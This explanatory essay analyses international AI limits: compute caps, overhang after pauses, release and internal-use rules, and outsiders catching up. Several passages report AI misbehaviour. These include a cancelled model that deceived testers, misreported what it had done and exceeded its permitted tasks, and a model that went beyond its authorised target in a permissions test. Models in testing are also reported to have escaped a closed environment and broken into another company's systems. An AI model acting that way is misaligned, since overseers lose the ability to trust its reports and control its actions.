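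A chip shortage and a cap on training FLOP also reward different research. Eight-bit arithmetic lets a chip do more operations per second but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it helps with a chip shortage but not with a FLOP cap. The same is true of DeepSeek's work on slow connections between chips. A mixture of experts reduces the operations per token, so it helps in both cases. Developers under a cap would look for ways to make models learn more from each FLOP, and unlike DeepSeek, they could use as many chips as they wanted for that research.

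Export controls give China a strong reason to build up its own chip industry, even if that means leaving 600,000 H200s in storage. An agreed cap on training compute would weaken that reason. A FLOP on a Huawei chip would count the same as one on an Nvidia chip, so domestic chips would not allow a larger training run. China would probably still want them in case the agreement collapsed.

### What a cap on pre-training alone would favour

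If governments capped only pre-training compute, the most obvious response would be to do more post-training on existing models. Suppose a developer initially uses a tenth as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, close to the share DeepSeek reported for V3.2. If the cap holds pre-training compute constant and post-training compute grows fivefold a year, the two are equal after 1.4 years. After three years, post-training uses 12.5 times as much compute as pre-training, and the cap covers only about 7% of the model's training compute.

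GPT-5 suggests that developers would readily accept this trade. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 relied on a very large pre-training run, but by then OpenAI and others had found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gave better returns. Epoch estimated that this method let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. Doing the same amount of reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and chips, so OpenAI apparently chose a smaller one.

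If Epoch's estimate is right, a cap on pre-training compute at GPT-4.5's level would not have affected GPT-5. OpenAI moved away from scaling up pre-training because the change was worthwhile, without a treaty requiring it.

Epoch did not expect the pattern to last, and predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Once post-training takes up a large share of the budget, a developer can no longer multiply it without greatly increasing the total. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient, because the model may write thousands of tokens for a single reward, whereas in pre-training it gets a correction on every token. Reinforcement learning also works only if the model sometimes succeeds, which is more likely when the base model is strong. A pre-training cap would therefore constrain developers more once they had used up the easy gains from post-training.

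Developers could also use more compute when the model answers. When DeepSeek's R1-Zero attempted each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, its score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. This took no extra training, but each answer took 64 times as much compute. A company couldn't offer this cheaply to millions of users, but it could easily afford it for its own research, where a few better answers might be worth a great deal. Aguirre's separate speed limit on running models would restrict this kind of use.

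The extra answers can also become training data. A developer can let a model work on a problem for a long time, keep the solutions that pass a check and train another model on them. DeepSeek tried this with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after direct reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained on examples written with R1's help. A pre-training cap would make such data more valuable, since developers would want to get as much as possible from every permitted FLOP. How much they could use this method would depend on whether the agreement counted the compute used to write the data.

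Training spread over several sites would benefit least. A cap on total pre-training compute gives developers no new reason to pursue it, because it saves no FLOP and the extra communication usually makes it slower. They already have a reason to pursue it, because enough electricity is hard to find in one place. A limit on the size of a data centre would give them another, which is presumably why the November export rule counts linked sites together.

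This would also change what AI systems are good at. Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts help most with mathematics and programming, while broad knowledge comes mostly from pre-training. DeepSeek's models are already strong in mathematics but have gaps in general knowledge. A cap on pre-training alone would probably push the whole industry in the same direction. Much of AI research is programming, so developers might lose relatively little of the AI ability they most need to automate their own work.

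## What happens when a temporary limit ends?

If chips keep accumulating during a temporary limit, developers can move faster once it expires, which cancels part of the delay. Researchers call the unused capacity a compute overhang. In a model published in November 2026, a two-year pause delays the most capable AI by only about one year. Freezing the chip stock as well would preserve the full two-year delay.

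### The argument

The case against temporary limits has four steps:

1. While a limit restricts what developers may train, chipmakers keep improving chips and companies keep buying them.
2. When the limit ends, developers can put the accumulated chips to work on training almost at once.
3. More compute makes progress faster, so developers recover some of the time they lost.
4. Faster progress is more dangerous, because people have less time to find the problems in one model before the next one arrives.

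*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum when GPT-4 was the leading model, concluded that a pause would be worse than no pause. Most pause proposals at the time did not cover hardware research, because chips have many other uses. If chip performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher by the end of a ten-year pause. The essay also argued that AI safety researchers would spend those years testing their ideas on outdated models.

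The 16-fold figure covers only better chips. Companies also buy more chips, and under a partial limit they keep improving their algorithms. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a reply written in August 2023, multiplied all three effects and estimated that the largest run after a three-year pause could be effectively 32,000 times larger. The growth rates used in the earlier calculations (fivefold a year for training compute and 3.5-fold for algorithms) give a figure of about 5,400.

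According to *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, the jump happens only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it. Developers must also be able to catch up with where they would have been without the limit. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, a two-year limit causes a two-year delay. AI Impacts expects something between full catch-up and no catch-up.

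A cap on single training runs would probably allow the fullest catch-up after it ends, because it doesn't slow algorithmic progress. By Whitfill and colleagues' equations, a developer with enough chips could make its next run 25 times larger after a two-year cap and be back on the old trend as soon as the run finished. In practice, some delay would remain because developers learn from each increase in scale. AI Impacts points out that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a developer that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier.

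### Would companies keep buying chips?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes the first step, arguing that a pause would reduce demand for everything that goes into AI progress, so investment in chips would fall and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the work missed during the pause also has to happen in sequence, so extra chips wouldn't speed it up much.

This is plausible for a long halt but weaker for a short, partial limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five best-resourced developers at probably less than half. These shares include chips that serve customers, which a training limit wouldn't affect. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported in May that AI companies wanted to expand faster than suppliers could deliver and that chip production was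 becoming the main constraint. If a few developers bought fewer chips, others would probably buy them. Investors might still cancel new factories if they expected governments to keep extending the limit.

History offers little support for the overhang argument. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event interrupted progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the war. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers could get them, the record rose very quickly from 1963 to 1965. It still didn't quite reach the old trend, and the rapid gains soon ended. The paper also found that governments rarely lift a ban completely. For example, after scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in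 1974, strict guidelines replaced the ban.

Readers of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggested the Washington Naval Treaty as a better example of overhang, because the United States built warships very quickly after it lapsed. But the available tonnage figures may be wrong by more than a factor of two, and the Second World War would have caused a building boom anyway.

The lack of precedents is only moderate evidence about AI. Most of these technologies may have depended mainly on research into the technology itself, as a commenter at AI Impacts noted, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute. Governments have also very rarely paused a strategically important technology and then fully released it, so few cases could have provided a precedent.

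### Is a later but steeper advance still worth having?

Even if developers caught up completely after a limit ended, it would have delayed any dangerous system they would otherwise have built while it was in force, giving governments time to prepare. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* treats this delay as the main effect of a pause and the later acceleration as a secondary effect, which people should not assume is larger.

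The difficulty is that time may be more useful just before powerful AI arrives. According to one reply to *AI pause will likely backfire*, a pause would probably delay powerful AI but shorten that critical period. The forecasters behind the AI Futures Model argue in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing down in that period is more useful than slowing down earlier, because the risks are higher and the AI systems available to help with safety research are better.

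*Against "argument from overhang risk"* responds that many people who worry about overhang already expect the critical period to last only a couple of years, and that they would lose much of it only if developers used up the extra capacity within months. The author considered that unlikely, but roughly that happens in the following model.

### How much delay survives

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the transition from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, later adds a follower country, but the basic model has a single leader:

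pace of capability = research productivity × (research compute)^(1/2)

Productivity rises tenfold over the transition because better AI helps with the research. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles only once a year. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months.

Gan says that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it only as an example. In the model, compute also grows at the same rate whatever the terms of the agreement, so the model leaves out any fall in chip investment that the agreement might cause.

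Suppose governments stop all capability research at the start of the transition and allow it again after d months. Developers still have to do the same research, but with more compute. Equation 18 in Gan's paper, with the 18-month transition put in, gives the time they then need:

months needed = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / 2^(d/12))

Gan uses the equation to find how much time a country has to respond to a rival's secret programme, but it applies equally to an open restart. The net delay is the length of the pause plus the months needed afterwards, minus the original 18. Gan doesn't report net delays, but does say that with a 36-month pause the leader would arrive at month 39.6, which matches the table.

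| Length of pause (months) | Transition after the pause | Net delay if compute keeps doubling every 6 months | Net delay if it doubles every 12 months during the pause | Net delay if compute is frozen during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 12 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 17.2 | 24 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 | 26.6 | 36 |

A one-year pause delays the transition by less than half a year because developers miss research at the beginning, when they have the least compute. At the starting level of compute, the whole transition would take 31.7 months, and the research missed during the pause would take 17.3. By the end, developers have about 3.3 times their starting research capacity, so they make up the missed research in 5.2 months.

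With a longer pause, a larger share of the delay remains, because the transition can't shrink by more than its original 18 months. But longer pauses also make the transition much faster. After a three-year pause, developers go through it five times as fast as they would have without one.

If governments freeze compute during the pause, developers resume with the chips they had when it began. The transition again takes 18 months, so the full delay remains and later progress is no faster. Gan uses this kind of pause to set the model's safety parameters.

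The model assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, which is on the high side, but correcting this changes little. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the value of OpenAI's compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computing every year, compute grows 2.9-fold, and the net delays become 6.2, 13.9 and 23.0 months. The exponent matters somewhat more. A two-year pause delays the transition by 13.7 months with an exponent of 0.4 and by 10.2 months with 0.79, the two earlier estimates of how strongly experiments speed up research.

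The length of the transition makes the biggest difference. Gan also tests a transition that takes 36 months at full speed, for which the equation gives net delays of only 2.0, 5.5 and 10.9 months. In a longer transition, more of the work happens late, when compute is plentiful, so missing the early part slows developers only a little. A pause well before the dangerous period might therefore achieve very little if chips kept accumulating at this rate.

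### Limiting chips

The most direct remedy is to slow the growth of the chip stock. In the table, halving the growth rate during a two-year pause adds almost five months to the net delay. Restricting new chip factories might have a more lasting effect. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argued that if a large factory opens five years late, the lost time is much harder to make up than it would be in software.

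Governments would also have to decide which chips to count. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Under this plan, even consumer chips could come under a tradable quota if their production approached twice today's level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Plan A nevertheless favours building more AI chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of its co-authors, argues that extra compute would let developers use safer but less efficient methods, and that chips are easier to guard than algorithms. The post also calls the extra chips "dry tinder", because they would speed up a renewed race if the agreement collapsed. It cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years.

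Plan A proposes putting the new American data centres in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could easily defend its chips so close to the other's territory, but each could destroy its own before leaving. An agreement that only caps training runs is unlikely to include anything like this, so limiting chip growth would be the more realistic safeguard.

### Restarting gradually

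Governments could also raise a cap in steps instead of removing it, as AI Impacts recommends. Suppose a two-year cap has left the largest runs 25 times smaller than they would have been, and the trend without a cap is still fivefold growth a year. If governments then raise the cap fivefold a year, the two-year delay is permanent. If they raise it tenfold a year, developers catch up with that trend in 4.6 years.

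A phase-out works only while the agreement remains in force, so a two-year cap followed by a phase-out that raises the limit tenfold each year requires an agreement lasting almost seven years. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that permitted compute would grow faster during a phase-out than it would have without the pause. It also argues that governments would be unlikely to stick to a careful schedule once rivals outside the agreement began to catch up.

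### Using the time for safety research

In Gan's model, the benefit of a pause comes mostly from safety research. If a rival keeps racing while the leader pauses for a year, the modelled chance of catastrophe is 71% if the leader gives all its compute to customers and 29% if it moves its compute for capability research to safety instead. But Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that good regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, so the figures are not independent evidence that the research would succeed.

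The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend about 5% of their compute on safety research at first, and perhaps 25% if the work proves useful. An agreement would have to stop companies from labelling capability research as safety work, so the project also suggests requiring them to publish the code and results of this research. Any gains in capability would then go to competitors too, so companies would have little reason to cheat.

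If a one-year pause begins twelve months into Gan's 18-month transition, the same equations give a net delay of 9.3 months instead of 5.2, and safety researchers can work with much stronger models, but those models also stay in use during the pause. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), includes a case in which safety research achieves nothing. A one-year pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because developers later pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. The model doesn't include any danger from speed itself, which is the danger described in the overhang argument. Even without that danger, a pause that begins after month 12.8 doesn't lower the risk in this case.

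## What would shared rules on releasing models change?

Governments could agree on when and how companies release finished models, rather than limiting training. Such rules would be much easier to check than a compute cap, because everyone can see when a model goes on sale. But they would do little to slow AI progress unless they also limited how companies use their own models for research.

### What each rule would restrain

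The mildest rule would require developers to let government evaluators test a model before release. If those tests run alongside the developer's own, the release date may not change. The rule's effect then depends on whether the developer can release a model that fails. If it can, the government gets only a warning, but if it can't, the rule is in effect a licensing requirement.

A waiting period would delay every model's release by a fixed time. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and has to hold each one for a month. After the first delay, customers still get a new model every six months, but each one is a month older at release. The company loses some revenue, and it would lose more if its competitors didn't have to wait.

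Lower revenue leaves less money for the next model, though the effect on pace is probably small. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a company with 5% less compute is 12 days behind where it would have been, and one with 30% less is 81 days behind. Investors can also make up for lost sales. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, seven weeks after cancelling a major release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

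Release delays might slow followers more than leaders, because a competitor can't distil a model until it has access to the model's answers. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and from using algorithms discovered in the United States. A waiting period would postpone distillation but not the use of those algorithms.

Developers could also give selected users access first. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, so the company initially limited it to businesses to give them time to fix vulnerabilities (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)). But it promised all paying ChatGPT users access within days (OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*). Staged access lets a company earn money from large customers before the wider release and gives rivals fewer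 accounts to copy from. However, somebody has to choose the early users, who get an advantage over everyone else.

Under a ban on publishing weights, companies could sell access to a model but not let people download it. Smaller developers would lose a free starting point for their own models. The ban would affect Chinese companies most, since they publish many of the best open-weight models.

None of these rules limits training, so a company could comply with all of them while training its next model. Limits on a company's own use of a model for AI research would slow research directly, though they are not strictly release rules because they apply inside the company.

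### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, but shelved the release in late September. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company's testers had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

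*OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) describes the result a good release rule would produce, in which testers find a problem and the model never reaches customers. According to the article, the base model, which is the result of pre-training, would still be used for further training. OpenAI could therefore keep the base, which often takes most of the compute, and try to correct the deception with new post-training.

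OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after customers would have received the cancelled version. The release decision may explain only part of this short delay, because OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg reported. The pause interrupted the development of new models, which a release rule would not do.

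The case also shows why a testing rule should cover every new version. OpenAI had built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the next version of Astra failed to meet the company's standard for staying within scope.

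### The gap between internal and public models

Companies use their best models before anyone else does. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to its own staff weeks before the launch. If a rule delays public release by another month and changes nothing else, the gap between internal and public models grows by a month.

How much capability a waiting period would keep from the public depends on the pace of progress. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, a model one month ahead has a time horizon 17% longer, and a model nine months ahead has one 4.3 times as long. If it doubles every three months, a model nine months ahead has a time horizon eight times as long. A fixed waiting period would therefore hide more capability as progress sped up.

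Legislators and outside researchers would then judge AI by models well behind the best ones, while companies used the best ones to develop their successors. The public would also face some of the risk from the best models without having access to them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A release rule would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing.

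If shared rules made selling a model slow and uncertain but left internal use unrestricted, companies would have more reason to keep their best models to themselves. They could sell weaker models and shift some of the chips that would have served customers to research. A company that depends on revenue wouldn't take this very far, but one that expected AI to speed up its research soon might.

Disclosure would let outsiders know about internal models without changing release dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document, has a section on internal deployment. It also rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). But OpenAI published the card on the day of the public launch. To inform outsiders before launch, a rule would have to require this information when internal use begins.

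### Keeping AI research nine months behind

The AI Futures Project has proposed a direct limit on internal use. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The nine-month figure is a best guess. The project wrote the proposal for American companies but expects an international version to be broadly similar.

The project's modelling suggests that, compared with the project's proposed compute limits, this rule would allow faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. A simplified calculation shows why the lag has the most effect in a fast takeoff, when AI rapidly accelerates its own development.

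Let x be the progress made since the rule began, measured in months of progress at the pace on that day. Suppose that research becomes twice as fast with every further k months of progress, because better AI systems are doing it. Without the rule, researchers use the newest model:

pace at time t = 2^(x(t) / k)

Under the rule, they use a model from nine months earlier:

pace at time t = 2^(x(t − 9) / k)

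The table shows how long developers would need to make 24 months of progress, assuming the first equation also held before the rule.

| Research speed doubles with every | Time needed without the rule | Time needed with the rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months of progress | 8.1 months | 20.2 months | 12.1 months |
| 12 months of progress | 13.0 months | 21.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 24 months of progress | 17.3 months | 22.4 months | 5.1 months |
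| no acceleration | 24 months | 24 months | none |

With the rule, every case takes 20 to 24 months, because even a very large improvement in AI can't speed up research until nine months later. The calculation leaves out chip shortages, which might slow the fastest case even without the rule, and assumes that every leading developer complies. But it supports the project's argument that people who doubt a rapid acceleration could accept the rule, since they would expect to lose little by it. The lag would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

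The rule could also let the public use a model before its developer can use it for research. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra weeks before its launch on 3 September, so it had probably finished training by August. Under a nine-month lag, OpenAI could still have sold it in September but could not have used it for AI research until about May 2027. The project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would help society respond.

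A company could still hold a model back, but it would have less reason to, because sales would be one of the few ways to benefit from the model in the meantime. A waiting period before release would reduce the public's head start, and a nine-month wait would remove it.

To enforce the lag, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was conducting or assisting AI research. Writing code for a new training method clearly counts. Work on the software that assigns jobs to chips in a data centre is harder to classify, because the same software may handle both customers' jobs and training runs.

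The project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. It could instead permit safety research only on the share of compute that it would reserve for published safety work.

Auditors would also have to decide when a model had finished training. If every small update restarted the nine months, companies might delay useful fixes. If updates didn't count, a company could give an old model extensive new post-training and keep using it for research.

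A developer could also get around a research lag by selling its newest model to a contractor and then buying training data that the model had written. The project suggests that companies under its compute limits agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data, and a research lag would need similar terms. The project says it hasn't evaluated limits on AI use in research as thoroughly as its main recommendations, so the nine-month rule is best treated as an early idea.

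### What the United States and China have now

The main American developers already voluntarily let the government test some models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements. The centre looks for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks and had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

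An executive order of 2 June added a programme focused on cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. If it does, the developer can give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The administration had considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

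Testing can last at most 30 days. The order doesn't require a developer to wait for the evaluators to finish (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), and it rules out mandatory licensing. In practice, companies may feel less free to refuse, because doing so could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny, as Mondaq notes.

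It is hard to judge how strict the programme is because the administration finalised the details in August but still hadn't published them in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The White House had shown a preview to large companies but not to most open-source developers. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) criticised this practice as favouring the biggest firms.

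White House officials told American companies at a private meeting on 4 August that the programme also leaves out Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times. The exemption has a limited effect, because the programme is voluntary and American evaluators can download an open-weight model and test it without permission, although by then it is too late to keep the model from the public.

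Under China's binding rules for public AI services, a company may have to pass a security assessment and file documents with the regulator before launch. After launch, it must follow content rules, protect users and label AI-generated material. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a public service. The rules seem to leave the same gap for a model that a company uses only for its own research.

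### What would a shared rule add?

The new US-China dialogue and incident channel don't restrain either country's AI development and have no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) therefore compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps that made rivals less likely to misread each other.

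A shared release rule would weaken the main commercial objection to delaying a model for safety reasons. An American company that delays now risks losing customers to a Chinese competitor, and vice versa. If both had to meet the same conditions, neither would gain by skipping tests. The rule could also cover open-weight models, which both governments' current arrangements largely leave out.

The two governments would struggle to share the tests themselves. The American programme relies on classified measures of cyber capability, and Chinese companies would be very unlikely to give unreleased models to the NSA. More realistically, each government could test its own companies' models for an agreed list of dangers and tell the other whether each model passed. The Straits Times reported before the November summit that Bessent hoped to compare testing methods with China, which would be a reasonable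 start.

Each side could easily see whether the other's companies released models early, but it couldn't easily tell whether the tests had been done honestly. A joint nine-month lag would be much harder to arrange. The AI Futures Project expects the two countries to have more trouble agreeing on outside auditors than the US government would have choosing them alone, and the countries may want deeper access to each other's companies.

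### Should developers publish their best models?

Open release lets many more people study a model, adapt it and find its weaknesses. Jensen Huang and other technology executives argue that open-weight models help AI development in the long run and improve its security. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, also supports American open models and warns that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours (The Straits Times). If an agreement otherwise encouraged secrecy, the public could still learn from open models roughly what companies had been able to do some months earlier.

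The main argument for limiting releases is that nobody can withdraw a published model. Users can modify it in ways its developer didn't intend, and a safeguard added later won't apply to existing copies. Dario Amodei wants mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models. Reviewing both seems more consistent than exempting open ones, since a company can still fix or switch off a closed model if testers missed something.

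A permanent ban on publishing weights would be hard to justify for models that pose no serious danger. A delay would make more sense for models that are very good at cyberattacks. Open-weight models already trail closed ones by several months on AISI's cyber tests, so defenders who get early access to the best closed models have some time to fix their software before attackers can download something comparable. A longer delay that applied only to weights would give defenders more time and let companies keep selling access to the same models.

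## Could countries outside the agreement cancel its effect?

Countries outside an agreement can weaken it by continuing to develop AI while members hold back. They may also attract companies and researchers who want to avoid the limits. But outsiders learn a great deal from the leading developers, so they would probably slow down too if the leaders did. In one recent model, a country six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely.

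### From a six-month lead to a 12-month catch-up

Gan's model of a pausing leader also includes a follower, which stands for a rival country. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the passage of capability from leader to follower by publication, copying, theft or distillation:

follower's monthly progress = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this rate. Diffusion fades as the follower gets closer, because it has less left to learn. If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then t months later it is:

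G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G₀ / a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the leader's lead in months was G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves a formula that depends only on u:

T / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

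A six-month lead becomes a 12-month catch-up time only if this ratio is 2, which requires u ≈ 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's initial progress.

For example, suppose the follower gains 1 point of capability a month from its own research and 3.9 from diffusion. At that combined rate of 4.9 points a month, a six-month lead is 29.4 points. After the leader halts, the follower gains about 20 points in the first six months and takes another six months to gain the remaining nine.

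The 12 months are an input to the model. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the strength of diffusion to match, so the 80% figure is only as reliable as those two estimates. The table shows how much the figure depends on them.

| American lead | Diffusion's share of progress if catching up takes 12 months | Catch-up time if diffusion supplies 80% |
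|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 8 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 12 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 16 months |

Open models trail closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. That gap would therefore suggest a catch-up time closer to eight months than to a year, unless Chinese developers depend almost entirely on American work.

A follower that does more of its own research catches up faster. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the follower's own research achieves only as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would. That looks low for a country with several large AI companies, some of which have published original methods. If diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81%, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6 months. With no diffusion, a follower catches up in six months if it has half the leader's compute, and in 4.4 months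 if it has the same amount.

The agreement's effect also depends on which countries stay outside it. If the United States and China both halted and the nearest outsider was a year behind, the simple formula implies that the outsider would take two years to catch up, assuming it relied on diffusion for 80% of its progress.

### How far can the leaders slow down?

A cap that slows the leaders without stopping them gives outsiders a moving target. If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap moves towards:

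(v − a) / δ

The follower never overtakes the leader if the leader's speed, v, is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research. If v is lower, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. In the example above, the leader used to gain 4.9 points a month and the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, so the leader could slow to about a fifth of its old pace without being overtaken.

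By the earlier estimate, members under a cap on single training runs would keep about 44% of their previous pace, well above a fifth. The gap with the outsider would still shrink from 29.4 points to about nine, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to just under six. If the members later stopped completely, an outsider would catch up in about half the time.

Countries outside the agreement could more easily cancel the effect of a freeze on all R&D compute, because the leaders' pace would keep falling. Within a year it would drop below a fifth of the old trend, so an uncapped follower would eventually pass them.

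In Gan's full model, the leader can slow down even more. At full speed, it spends half its compute on capability research, but it stays ahead as long as it spends at least 0.86%. If it spends only 0.5%, and a quarter of its compute goes to safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed when both are equally capable, and because research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute. A more self-reliant follower would raise the threshold considerably.

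### Does American restraint slow China too?

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, and gives this as one reason for the United States to slow down even without a treaty. Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. The project also argues that American companies are far from secure against theft by a government, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might obtain it soon afterwards. If they slowed down and rushed to improve their security, the United States could have a larger lead when it matters most.

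The project adds that China might follow the American example, and that the United States could speed up again if China were about to pass it. A government that had slowed down on its own could probably speed up quickly, but one bound by a treaty would first have to suspend or renegotiate its commitments.

After the leaders stopped, Chinese companies could keep learning from published methods and existing models until they caught up, which is why the 12-month estimate still relies so heavily on this diffusion. They would then have nobody ahead to learn from. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower overtakes the leader, but then advances so slowly that the leader restarts and still reaches the end of the transition first.

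This result depends on the leader continuing to accumulate chips during the pause. Freezing the chip stock is the best protection against a sudden acceleration when a limit ends, but here it would also make it much harder for the leader to recover its position. Governments that expected a serious rival to stay outside the agreement might reasonably refuse to freeze their chip stocks.

They could instead make diffusion harder. In Gan's model, halving diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. The model leaves out the cost and feasibility of both, so the comparison doesn't show which is better value. Some ways to limit diffusion already exist, such as tighter security and delays before companies publish a model's weights. China may also limit overseas access to advanced models. Its officials have discussed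 this with industry, according to *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, an Indian Express opinion column by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution. If the US and China both limited access, third countries would have much less to learn from.

### What happens to the risk if an outsider races?

Gan also estimates the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe. Gan sets the leader's chance of causing one at 75% if it races alone, a figure the AI Futures Project offered as an example. Gan assumes the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

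The results depend mostly on whether the danger from both countries ends when one finishes the transition by building AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main case, Gan assumes that it does, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to defend against the other's. In the alternative, the second country keeps creating risk until it finishes too. Safety research continues during the pauses in the table.

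| Policy | Catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, follower races | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | not reported |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader limits its monthly risk, follower races | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for research, follower races | 87% | 97% |
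| Leader spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety, follower races | 41% | 86% |

In the main case, the follower's participation makes little difference to a one-year pause, lowering the risk only from 29% to 27%. It matters much more for a longer pause, because the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken. A mutual pause of 36 months lowers the risk to 2.3%.

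In the main case, Gan assumes that the winner neutralises another country's AI programme, but does not model how this would happen. The alternative is much less encouraging, because even a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. Most of the apparent benefit of a pause therefore depends on a neutralisation that may never happen.

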